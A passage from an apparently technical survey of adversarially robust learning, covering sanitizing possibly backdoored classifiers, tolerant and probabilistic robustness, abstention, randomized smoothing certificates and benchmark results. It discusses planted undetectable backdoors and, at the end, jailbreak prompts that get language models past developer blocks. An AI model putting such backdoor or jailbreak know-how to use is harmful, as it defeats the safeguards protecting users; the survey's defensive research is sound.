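The Gaussian assumption is just as restrictive, because it fixes the scale of the attack. The radius r is measured in standard deviations of a single coordinate, and the theorem covers only r ≤ 1. If a CIFAR-10 pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.25, an attack of 8/255 per pixel can move an image a distance of about 7 standard deviations. On Gaussian data, no classifier that gives each label to half of the inputs could be robust to this attack, because all but about three inputs in a trillion would lie within that distance of the other label. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are separated at this attack radius, so the Gaussian model leaves out the structure that makes robust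 image classification possible.

Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to strongly log-concave distributions, whose densities fall off at least as fast as some Gaussian's. The extension depends on an approximation result that other researchers announced in September 2026. Photographs form separate clusters, so they don't fit the strong log-concavity assumption either.

A class this broad can't be learned efficiently without some assumption. Suppose the inputs are exponentially many points, all far apart, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. Any labelling of them is robust, and knowing the labels of some points doesn't help predict the labels of the others, so a learner may need exponentially many examples.

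### Repairing a classifier without assumptions about the data

A learner that already has a good classifier faces an easier task. In *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, Zampetakis (2026) presented joint work with Cai, Mamali, Sotiraki and Yu on repairing a classifier trained by someone else. In their example, a bank buys a program that decides on loan applications. The company that trained it may have hidden a backdoor that lets an applicant reverse the decision with a small change to the form. Even an honestly trained program may have adversarial examples. In both cases, the decision boundary passes too close to too many applicants.

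Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects. Testable sanitization therefore allows the algorithm to repair the classifier instead of testing it for one. The algorithm can query the classifier f at any point and draw inputs from the data distribution. It must either reject f or return a robust classifier g that agrees with f on all but an ε fraction of inputs. To rule out algorithms that reject everything, the definition requires the algorithm to return such a g whenever f belongs to a specified class, such as the classifiers with a small boundary volume.

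According to the abstract in the STOC 2026 programme, the algorithm achieves this for all classifiers with a small boundary, but ε can't be arbitrarily small. How small it can be depends on the size of the boundary, and this dependence is essentially optimal. If the boundary is also smooth, any ε is possible. The results cover halfspaces and the signs of polynomials.

The guarantee holds for every data distribution, but only at a smaller attack radius. Lange and colleagues report that if f has a small boundary volume at radius r, g is robust only at a radius of about r/√n, and that this reduction is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors.

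Such a factor could arise, for example, when f is repaired by averaging over random noise. When nothing is known about the data, f may behave arbitrarily at points further than r from any input, so the noise can have length at most about r. Spread over n coordinates, this noise is only about r/√n in each, and averaging protects against shifts of about that size. The 2025 corrector could use noise about 10√n times as long as the attack because the distribution was known to be well behaved in every direction.

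For CIFAR-10 images, √n is about 55. Suppose a classifier has a small boundary volume at a Euclidean radius of 1.74, which is enough to change every pixel value by 8/255. After repair, it would be guaranteed robust only at a radius of about 0.03, which is enough to change a single value by 8/255. For a loan application with 25 numerical entries, the radius would shrink only by a factor of about 5.

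## Which weaker guarantees are easier to obtain?

Robust learning becomes simpler if the learner is compared with classifiers attacked at a slightly larger radius, must resist most perturbations rather than all, or may decline to answer. Each of these changes gives up some protection. By contrast, judging the classifier by the true label of the perturbed input makes learning harder. The 2026 bagging theorem shows that the full guarantee is achievable with as few examples as ordinary learning needs in the worst case, but the weaker guarantees can still reduce the number of RERM calls, avoid a vote over many classifiers, or work without a perturbation set.

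### A larger radius for the benchmark

An attack radius such as 8/255 is only a rough guess at how much an image can change before people notice, so matching the best classifier at exactly that radius is a somewhat arbitrary goal. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, therefore allow a tolerance γ > 0. With high probability, the learner's output h must satisfy

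robust risk of h at radius r ≤ (lowest robust risk in H at radius (1 + γ)r) + ε.

How much a tolerance raises the benchmark depends on how far apart the classes are. For the six points on a line, some threshold is perfectly robust at every radius below 1.5. If r = 1, the benchmark therefore stays at 0 for any tolerance below 0.5, but rises to 1/6 at a tolerance of 0.5. The SVHN images measured earlier also allow a robust labelling up to about 1.5 times the usual radius, though H might not contain it.

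With tolerance, a learner can train without any attack. The perturb-and-smooth algorithm has three steps.

1. Replace each training input with a random point within (1 + γ)r of it, and keep the label.
2. Train an ordinary PAC learner on these points.
3. Give each new input the majority label that the trained classifier assigns to points within γr of it.

Suppose an attack moves x to z, at most r away. The ball of radius γr around z lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and fills a fraction (1 + 1/γ)^(−n) of its volume, where n is the number of coordinates. If the classifier errs on less than a third of that fraction of the large ball, it errs on less than a third of the small one, so the majority label at z is correct. The ordinary error must therefore be 3(1 + 1/γ)^n times smaller than the target robust risk, and the number of examples grows by the same factor. In two dimensions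 with γ = 1, the factor is 12. For a CIFAR-10 image with γ = 0.1, it exceeds 10^3199.

Without tolerance, the algorithm can fail. Suppose −1 has label 0, 1 has label 1, and the adversary can move either point by any distance less than 1. Only the threshold 0 is robust, and training on random perturbations has no chance of finding it exactly.

Ashtiani and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on n by boosting before smoothing. The error falls exponentially with the number of boosting rounds, so on the order of n log(1 + 1/γ) rounds make it small enough. For the same CIFAR-10 case, their proof uses about 130,000 rounds.

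### One call to RERM

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, reduced training to a single RERM call. Their learner runs RERM at radius (1 + γ)r and smooths the resulting classifier over radius γr. In the realizable setting it needs on the order of

(d/ε)(log d + n log(1 + 1/γ)) + (1/ε) log(1/δ)

examples, up to logarithmic factors.

After smoothing, only errors that fill a substantial part of a small ball matter. VC theory guarantees that each large ball contains a finite set of points with at least one in every such error region, for every classifier in H. This set has k points, where k is on the order of d(1 + 1/γ)^n. We can treat the adversary as having only these k perturbations, so the earlier bound of order d log k for finite perturbation sets applies, even if the learner doesn't know the points.

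Smoothing also corrects the classifiers used in the impossibility theorem, since those classifiers mislabel only isolated points. A second version of the algorithm, for the agnostic setting, covers the space with a grid and runs RERM against the grid points within (1 + γ)r of each example. It then gives each new input the label of its nearest grid point.

Ashtiani and colleagues call these learners "almost proper" because the output is a slightly altered version of one member of H. The alteration is necessary in general. They proved that, even for Euclidean balls, for any chosen limit on the tolerance there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails at every tolerance up to that limit.

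A proper learner is enough if the class is regular. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* calls a class regular if there is some α > 0 such that, for every classifier in the class, each point lies in a ball of radius α whose points all get the same label. If such a classifier makes an error at one point, it therefore makes the same error on a whole ball containing that point, and a fine enough grid must have a point in that ball. Halfspaces are regular, and so are classes whose decision boundaries are all smooth enough.

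The learner widens every perturbation set by a random distance of at most γ (here an absolute distance), runs RERM, and returns the result unchanged. The distance is random because the lowest robust risk on the sample may jump at some particular width. That risk can only rise with the width and can't exceed 1, so large jumps are rare. The number of examples is on the order of

(d·n/ε²) log(nD/(εγδ)),

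where D is the largest diameter of any perturbation set.

This result allows perturbation sets of any shape, and for some of them tolerance makes proper learning possible even for halfspaces. Without tolerance, no proper learner can handle every choice of perturbation sets for halfspaces whose boundaries pass within a fixed distance W of the origin. The proof cuts a sphere of radius slightly more than W into pieces. Every such halfspace gives some part of the sphere the label 1, and for each piece, some halfspace gives that label to points on the sphere only within that piece. All inputs have label 0, and each piece belongs to the perturbation sets of m out of 3m inputs, so every halfspace fails on at least m inputs, as in the impossibility theorem. Such perturbation sets are unlikely to describe a practical attack.

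### What tolerance still offers after 2026

The table leaves out constants and other logarithmic factors, and covers the realizable setting.

| Method | Benchmark radius | Examples | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth, 2022 | (1 + γ)r | (d/ε)(1 + 1/γ)^n | One call to an ordinary learner |
| Boosting and smoothing, 2022 | (1 + γ)r | (d/ε) n log(1 + 1/γ) | Order of n log(1 + 1/γ) rounds |
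| RERM and smoothing, 2025 | (1 + γ)r | (d/ε) n log(1 + 1/γ) | One RERM call |
| Bagging, 2026 | r | d/ε | Order of d* RERM calls |

The tolerant bounds improved on the 2019 bound's dependence on d, but bagging also removes the dependence on n and γ, as Montasser notes. For CIFAR-10-sized inputs and γ = 0.1, n log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400, so the tolerant bounds now give the worse guarantee on sample size.

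It still has the advantage of needing only one training run. If each RERM call means adversarially training a large network, one call takes far less computation than the order of d* calls that bagging makes. But Montasser's proof that fewer than d* calls can fail uses specially built perturbation sets, so it doesn't show that perturbations limited by an ordinary distance require that many.

Predictions take more computation than with a single classifier, but not much more than with a large vote. Whenever the proof guarantees a correct label, fewer than a third of the neighbours are wrong, so a vote among 83 random neighbours is right with at least 99% probability. Adding 42 more neighbours reduces the chance of error tenfold. Getting enough data is harder, because the proof requires thousands of examples per unit of VC dimension, which is out of reach for large networks.

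Tolerance also simplifies learning from unlabelled inputs. In the realizable setting, the 2025 method runs RERM on every possible labelling of the unlabelled sample and keeps each classifier that withstands all attacks on that sample. It then uses a smaller labelled sample to select one of them. The number of labels depends mainly on VC_U, computed at the larger radius, instead of d. Although the method is simple to state, running it as described on 1,000 unlabelled inputs would take 2^1000 RERM calls.

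### Resisting most perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the guarantee by counting a failure only if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of perturbations drawn at random, usually uniformly from U(x).

In high dimensions, a guarantee against most perturbations instead of all of them gives up most of the protection. When random perturbations are drawn from a Euclidean ball of radius r in 3,072 dimensions, about 99% of them move an input towards a halfspace's boundary by less than 0.042r, because most of a random perturbation runs parallel to the boundary. A halfspace that resists 99% of these perturbations may therefore fail against a deliberate perturbation of size about r/24.

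For the same reason, probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy only slightly. Robey and colleagues proved that for two Gaussian classes and any fixed ρ > 0, the best linear classifier's probabilistic risk exceeds the lowest ordinary error by at most O(1/√n). For worst-case attacks, the gap doesn't vanish as n grows.

Their training method minimises the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of randomly drawn perturbations. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The third column shows the share of images for which the network labelled at least 99% of randomly perturbed copies correctly.

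| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust to 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistic method scored much higher than the other methods on its own measure and kept nearly all the ordinary accuracy, but the network had almost no defence against an attacker. Training with a smaller ρ improved accuracy under attack but lowered ordinary accuracy. The guarantee is useful against random disturbances, such as sensor noise, but not against someone searching for errors.

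### Which relaxations still defeat proper learners?

Robey and colleagues also argued that probabilistic robustness needs fewer examples than worst-case robustness. For any small ρ₀, they built a class for which worst-case robustness takes on the order of log(1/ρ₀) examples, while a constant number is enough for probabilistic robustness with any ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀.

The weaker guarantee is not easier to obtain for every class. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* proves that for every ρ below 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn, even when the perturbations are uniform over an ℓ_p ball. The proof adapts the 2019 construction. Around each input, all classifiers mislabel the same region, which has probability exactly ρ, so an error on any further region, however small, puts a classifier over the limit. These small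 regions replace the isolated exceptional points, and the rest of the argument is nearly the same.

The sharp cut-off at ρ causes this failure. One alternative is the loss min(s/ρ, 1), which rises gradually with s, the share of perturbations that the classifier mislabels. Minimising this loss on the sample learns every class of finite VC dimension d with on the order of d/(ρ²ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof works because the loss depends on an average over perturbations. The ordinary VC bound applies for each perturbation rule fixed in advance, and averaging over the rules doesn't increase the Rademacher complexity.

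Another option keeps the cut-off but compares the learner with the best classifier at a stricter level ρ* < ρ. A proper learner then needs on the order of d/((ρ − ρ*)²ε²) examples. For example, if the learner may err on 2% of perturbations and the classifiers it competes with may err on 1%, it needs about 10,000 times the usual d/ε² examples.

RERM also has a guarantee of this kind. For any fixed distribution over perturbations, with on the order of d/(ρ²ε²) examples, its risk at level ρ is at most ε above the lowest worst-case robust risk in H. This holds even for the class on which RERM can't guarantee worst-case robustness. Each bad classifier in that class fails only at isolated points, which a uniformly random perturbation almost never hits.

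### Declining to answer

Attackers aren't limited to small changes. Spammers have slipped explicit images past filters by pasting large coloured rectangles over them. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) therefore assume that the training inputs come from a distribution P but let the test inputs come from any distribution Q. In a stricter version, an adversary who knows P, the training data and the trained classifier chooses each test input individually.

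In return, the classifier may abstain, and the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before deciding where it should abstain. The true labelling rule must belong to H and stay the same after training. An error is an accepted test input whose true label differs from the prediction. This true-label definition does not use a perturbation set.

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples with ordinary ERM.
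2. Look for another classifier c in H that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which c and h disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such c exists.

If h were still wrong on many accepted test inputs, the true rule would qualify as c, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Because each c agrees with h on the training inputs, the algorithm rejects few new inputs from P. Finding c requires only an ERM program, so the learner never has to run an attack.

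With m training examples and m test inputs, the sum of the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P is at most on the order of √(d/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this rate is unavoidable. It is much slower than the d/m rate of ordinary learning. For d = 10 and m = 100,000, √(d/m) is 1% and d/m is 0.01%.

The unlabelled test inputs are essential, as *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) also emphasises. If the learner decided what to reject before seeing them, an adversary could find one input that the learner accepts and mislabels, then submit it thousands of times. A learner that sees the whole batch can detect the repetition. For example, suppose the true rule assigns label 1 to points inside some interval on a line and 0 to all others, but every training input has label 0. The interval could lie in any gap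 between training inputs. If the learner rejects the test inputs in every gap that contains more than k of them and labels the rest 0, it makes at most k mistakes, because the interval fits in only one gap.

The classifier may still reject many attacked inputs. Its rejection rate on Q is at most its rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If Q produces only inputs that P never would, the distance is 1 and the classifier may reject everything. An attacker could cause this with imperceptible changes to every image, which would make the system useless even though abstention protects against wrong answers.

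Because the method needs a batch, it also can't be used in many systems that must answer immediately, though Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image filter could flag rejected images for inspection once a day. They warn that rejections may disproportionately affect people who are underrepresented in the training data. The achievable guarantee is also weaker when no rule in H is perfect. If the best rule errs on 1% of both training and test data, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below the order of √0.01, or 10%.

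Montasser cites Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty (2023) and Edelman and Goel (2026) as extending this model to sequences where an adversary injects inputs.

### When the true label can change

Under the true-label definition, a prediction on a perturbed input is correct if it matches that input's own true label. The true rule therefore has zero robust risk at every radius, so a robust classifier always exists. But the learner needs the true labels of all nearby inputs, and the training data contain only those of the original inputs.

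Gourdeau proved that this makes learning impossible without assumptions about the distribution. For strings of n bits, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable on every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. (A class is trivial if it contains a single rule, or just a rule and its opposite.)

An example with two rules on three-bit strings shows why. One rule outputs 1 if the first bit is 1, and the other outputs 1 if the first two bits are both 1. Suppose that every example is the string 000, which both rules label 0. The adversary can change it to 100, on which the rules disagree. However many examples the learner sees, it can only guess the label of 100, and a wrong guess gives a robust risk of 1. Under the original-label definition, the learner could answer 0 everywhere and have a robust risk of 0.

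Learning remains hard even under a well-behaved distribution if the adversary can flip many bits. For monotone conjunctions, which output 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1, Gourdeau proved that learning under the uniform distribution takes at least on the order of 2^b examples against b flips. For strings of n = 1,024 bits, 2^b is 1,024 when b = 10 and about 10^30 when b = 100. The number of examples can therefore stay polynomial in n only if b grows no faster than log n. The same lower bound holds for every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including decision lists and halfspaces.

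The difficulty comes from rules with long lists. If the true rule lists 2b bits, a random string has label 1 with probability 4^(−b), which is about one in a trillion for b = 20. A realistic sample would contain only the label 0, so the learner could not tell from it which bits are on the list. Yet in more than half of all strings, at most b of the listed bits are 0, so the adversary can reach a string with true label 1 by changing those 0s to 1s.

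When b is of order log n, a polynomial number of examples is enough. Gourdeau proved this for monotone conjunctions under any distribution that gives similar probabilities to neighbouring strings, and then for k-decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that each test at most k bits.

### Asking about nearby inputs

If the training labels don't reveal enough, the learner could use local membership queries, which ask for the true label of any string close to a training example. For conjunctions under the uniform distribution, Gourdeau showed that the number of examples and queries must still grow exponentially with b. In a typical string, about half the bits listed in the conjunction are 0. The learner would have to flip all of these to see the label 1, but it can change only a few bits in total.

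Local equivalence queries are more powerful. The learner submits a classifier and a training example, and receives either confirmation that the classifier agrees with the true rule on every string within λ flips of the example or a string on which they disagree. In the example with 000, one query with λ = 1 settles the label of 100. For photographs, answering such a query would require a perfect attack and a person to label what it finds.

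If λ equals the adversary's budget b, the learner can succeed under every distribution by minimising the true-label robust risk on its sample. Mistake bounds from online learning then limit the number of queries. If λ is even slightly smaller than b, distribution-free learning is again impossible for a wide variety of classes, because a disagreement may lie just beyond the range of the queries. For halfspaces over real-valued inputs, no finite number of queries is enough in general. Gourdeau obtained a finite bound by limiting the adversary's precision, so that it can exploit only disagreements that fill a small ball.

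## What do these results guarantee for neural networks in use?

The worst-case theorems guarantee nothing for networks of practical size trained on today's datasets. The usable guarantees come from certificates for individual inputs, and from counting how many held-out inputs have a certificate.

### The best bound with 50,000 images

If some member of H is perfectly robust, Hanneke and Shaeiri bound the expected robust risk of binomial bagging by 60d/(m + 1), where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of training examples. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound exceeds 1 once d exceeds 833, and it then guarantees nothing because risk is never above 1. To guarantee an expected robust risk of at most 10%, d could be at most 83.

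Even a single halfspace is too complex for this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so halfspaces over these images have VC dimension d = 3,073, and the bound is about 3.7. Any network architecture that can represent every linear classifier has at least this VC dimension, and networks with millions of weights have a far larger one. The theorem also covers only two labels, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten.

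A sharper constant would not change much. Solving the inequality in the counting proof exactly, instead of rounding up to 60, gives a constant of about 32 for large d, which raises the limit from 833 to about 1,550.

No theorem of this kind can give a better guarantee for large networks. Suppose d is at least 100,000, so that H can label some set of 100,000 inputs in every possible way. Suppose also that these inputs are equally likely and that a coin flip fixes the label of each. A sample of 50,000 draws misses about 61% of the inputs, and a learner can only guess the labels of those, so its expected error is about 30% even without an adversary. A guarantee for every distribution must hold for this one too. Photographs are much easier to classify than inputs with random labels, but a proof can give a better bound for them only if it assumes something about photographs.

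### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

The theorem also assumes exact RERM, which adversarial training only approximates. According to *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021), adversarially trained networks can reach nearly zero robust error on the CIFAR-10 training images. That error is measured under a particular attack, but the counting proof requires zero error under every allowed attack. The networks' error on test images still grows large as the attack radius used in training increases, even without an attack on those images.

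Longer adversarial training can increase robust test error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked this error throughout training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and called the increase robust overfitting.

| Dataset | Attack radius per pixel | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
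| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In the CIFAR-10 run, they cut the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test error reached its minimum shortly after the first cut and then rose, while the robust training loss kept falling. This pattern is rare in ordinary training of large networks.

Smoother learning-rate schedules and different network sizes did not prevent the effect. Penalties on the weights and most kinds of data augmentation did no better than stopping early. Only training with additional unlabelled images beat early stopping, and it did so only at some points, with results that varied widely from one pass to the next.

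Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, then among the best methods, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues reproduced it and measured an error of 44.1% at the best point in training and 50.6% at the end. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 43.2%.

Practitioners therefore get better networks by stopping training well before the robust training loss reaches its minimum, so the networks they use are further from exact RERM than networks trained for longer.

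### Robust accuracy on current benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network on each benchmark, next to the best accuracy any ordinary network has reached on the same dataset.

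| Dataset | Attack | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

In 2020, the best robust accuracy was about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. It has since risen substantially, especially on ImageNet, but known attacks still defeat the best networks on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of ImageNet images. The newest network on the leaderboard is from 2024.

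Part of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture, the average loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points across the four benchmarks. In CIFAR-10, the distances between differently labelled images are larger than these attacks can bridge, so they don't force such a loss.

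All four networks in the table use the method of *MeanSparse* (2024), which alters a network after training to suppress small variations of its internal features around their averages. The paper also presents an attack designed to account for this alteration. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, but MeanSparse still gave a significant improvement.

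AutoAttack does not adapt its attacks to the defence being tested. RobustBench therefore invites attacks tailored to individual networks and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated so far for each. These figures are still upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

### Would bagging help?

Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve robustness on new data or reduce robust overfitting. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. They also suggest that bagging may work somewhat like enlarging a network, though they don't prove that the two are equivalent. If they were, bagging would probably not stop robust overfitting either, because Rice and colleagues found that changing the size of the network did not stop it.

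The closest experiments combine networks that differ in ways other than their training samples. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by taking a vote among adversarially trained networks that an algorithm selected from a pool. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) trained eight small networks from different random starting points and picked one at random for each input. Each network alone had a robust accuracy of about 62% against Euclidean attacks, and picking at random improved this by less than three percentage points.

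This small gain matters for the bagging proofs. The attacker has to choose a perturbation before the system picks one of the eight networks, so the system's error on an image is the largest share of the networks that any single perturbation fools. Montasser's proof works because this error can be tiny on average even when every classifier is fragile. For these eight networks, the average was still at least 35%, compared with about 38% for a single network, so one perturbation usually fools nearly all the networks that are vulnerable on an image.

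Networks trained on different random halves of the data might have less in common. But each would have only half of the images to train on, and robust accuracy depends heavily on the amount of training data.

### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof. Take any classifier f, and let the smoothed classifier g return the label that f gives most often to copies of the input with random noise. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If f returns this label with probability p > 1/2, then g gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

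R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this formula. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R = 0.64. If the learner also knows that no other label has a probability above p₂, the radius becomes

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

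which is larger when several labels share the remaining probability.

The proof considers how much an attack δ can reduce p. Among all classifiers that return the label with probability p around x, the one that suffers most is a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that halfspace, the probability around x + δ is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < R. In the example, an attack of length 0.5 can reduce the probability from 0.9 to 0.61 at worst, so the label keeps its majority. The argument uses nothing about f except p, so it applies to a network of any size and architecture.

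Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound for p with 99.9% confidence. The certificate for each image therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per image.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the estimate stays slightly below 1, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is about 3.2σ. A larger σ raises the limit, but the added noise makes the images harder to classify, so the classifier does worse at small radii.

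Plain predictions need far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Without violating the certificate, an attacker can make abstentions much more common by moving images to points where the leading label has barely half of the votes.

### Current certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. The main improvement since 2019 has been to clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for this method on ImageNet with two fixed noise levels and for its own method, which chooses the noise level for each image.

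| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion model, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion model, σ = 1 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The zero results from the limit on R. Because Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies, no certificate with σ = 0.5 can extend beyond 1.6.

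If the noise level depends on the image, an attacker might change the noise level instead of the label. Sun and colleagues rule this out by using a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level. Its certificate gives the distance an attack would have to move the image to change that choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The error probabilities of the two certificates are added together. Certification takes about 60% longer than with a fixed noise level. On ImageNet, the method certifies images at every radius in the table, but up to a radius of 1.5 it certifies fewer than a fixed noise level of 0.5 does.

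Emmanouilidis and colleagues cite higher figures for another diffusion-based method, DensePure, which reaches 67.0% at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2. When they timed it, DensePure took about 36 minutes per image. Their own method reaches 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method in their table. But its radii depend on how quickly a network's output can change near the input, and they estimate this rate instead of proving an upper limit. If the estimate is too low, the certificate can be wrong, so their method's figures are not proven in the same sense as the others.

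Measured accuracy under attack is much higher than certified accuracy. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench labels 87.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack, while the best smoothing method in that comparison certifies about 60%. The two figures come from different classifiers. The RobustBench network's true robust accuracy could be well below 87%, and the smoothed classifier may be robust on many images that it cannot certify.

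The gap is much wider for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover every change of up to 8/255 per pixel. The method of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.83% of test images at that radius, whereas the best RobustBench network withstands AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit on 75.28%. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a certificate of radius 0.5 covers all perturbations only up to about a third of 1/255 per pixel, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

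### From certified test images to the population

Certificates on held-out images lead to a guarantee about new ones without any VC theory. Suppose a finished classifier labels 6,000 of 10,000 held-out images correctly, each with a certificate for the whole perturbation set. Record 1 for each of these images and 0 for the others. Since the classifier was fixed before anyone drew the images, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of these records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate is at least

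0.6 − √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0122. So with 95% confidence, the classifier is right on at least 58.8% of the population under every allowed attack, and its robust risk is at most 41.2%. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, as in randomized smoothing, the guarantee falls to 58.7%.

The margin of error depends only on the number of held-out images, so it is the same for a halfspace and a network with a billion weights. With 500 images, the number that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet, it would be 5.5 points instead of 1.2. This calculation only measures a classifier after training, whereas a PAC theorem can guarantee in advance that training will produce a good one.

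The held-out images must play no part in training. If a developer uses them to choose the best of k finished classifiers, the calculation still works with ln(k/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For k = 200, the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.0 points. Rice and colleagues picked their best stopping points on the test images, so the lowest errors they report are slightly too low. But by this calculation, choosing among 200 stopping points could explain only about 2 of the 8.2 points by which robust error rose on CIFAR-10.

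The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. If a tenth of future images come from another source, the guarantee drops from 58.8% to 52.9%, because the classifier may fail on that entire tenth. An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter will pick one that the classifier is vulnerable on, and the guarantee allows up to 41.2% of the population to be vulnerable.

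A certificate for an individual input doesn't depend on the distribution. When a system receives a possibly altered image z, it can compute a certificate at z. If the certified radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the original image lies within that radius, so the attack has not changed the label. The label may still be wrong, as it can be for any unaltered image.

### When the perturbation set is wrong

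Every guarantee so far applies only to the specified perturbation set U. If real attackers can also use perturbations outside U, a classifier with zero robust risk over U can still have high robust risk over the larger set. In the example of six points on a line, the threshold 4.5 withstands every attack of radius 1 but fails on two of the six points at radius 2.

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can move it far outside every perturbation set in the tables above, though people barely notice the shift. If a CIFAR-10 image is black on the left and white on the right, the shift turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white or the reverse. Each value in that column changes by the largest possible amount, and the Euclidean distance between the two images is 9.8.

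Randomized smoothing doesn't automatically extend to such changes. Cohen and colleagues proved that if we know only p about f, Gaussian noise protects against exactly the perturbations within a Euclidean ball. For any perturbation outside that ball, some f with the same p makes the smoothed classifier fail. Emmanouilidis and colleagues list other kinds of attack, including changes to an image's content, as an open problem for their method.

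A perturbation set can also be too large. If it allows the few strokes that turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a benchmark that uses it will still count 3 as the correct answer.

### Why prompts have no agreed perturbation set

Hanneke and Shaeiri mention adversarial prompts and jailbreaks among the newer forms of adversarial attack. These get a language model to produce answers that its developers meant to block. Their theorem allows any perturbation set U(x), including a set of texts, so it could in principle apply to a filter that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The difficulty is deciding which texts U(x) should contain.

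A small change to a photograph's pixel values almost always preserves its meaning, but text has no comparable measure of distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a translation can change every word and leave the request the same. A set based on the number of changed words would therefore include prompts that should have a different label and exclude many that should have the same one.

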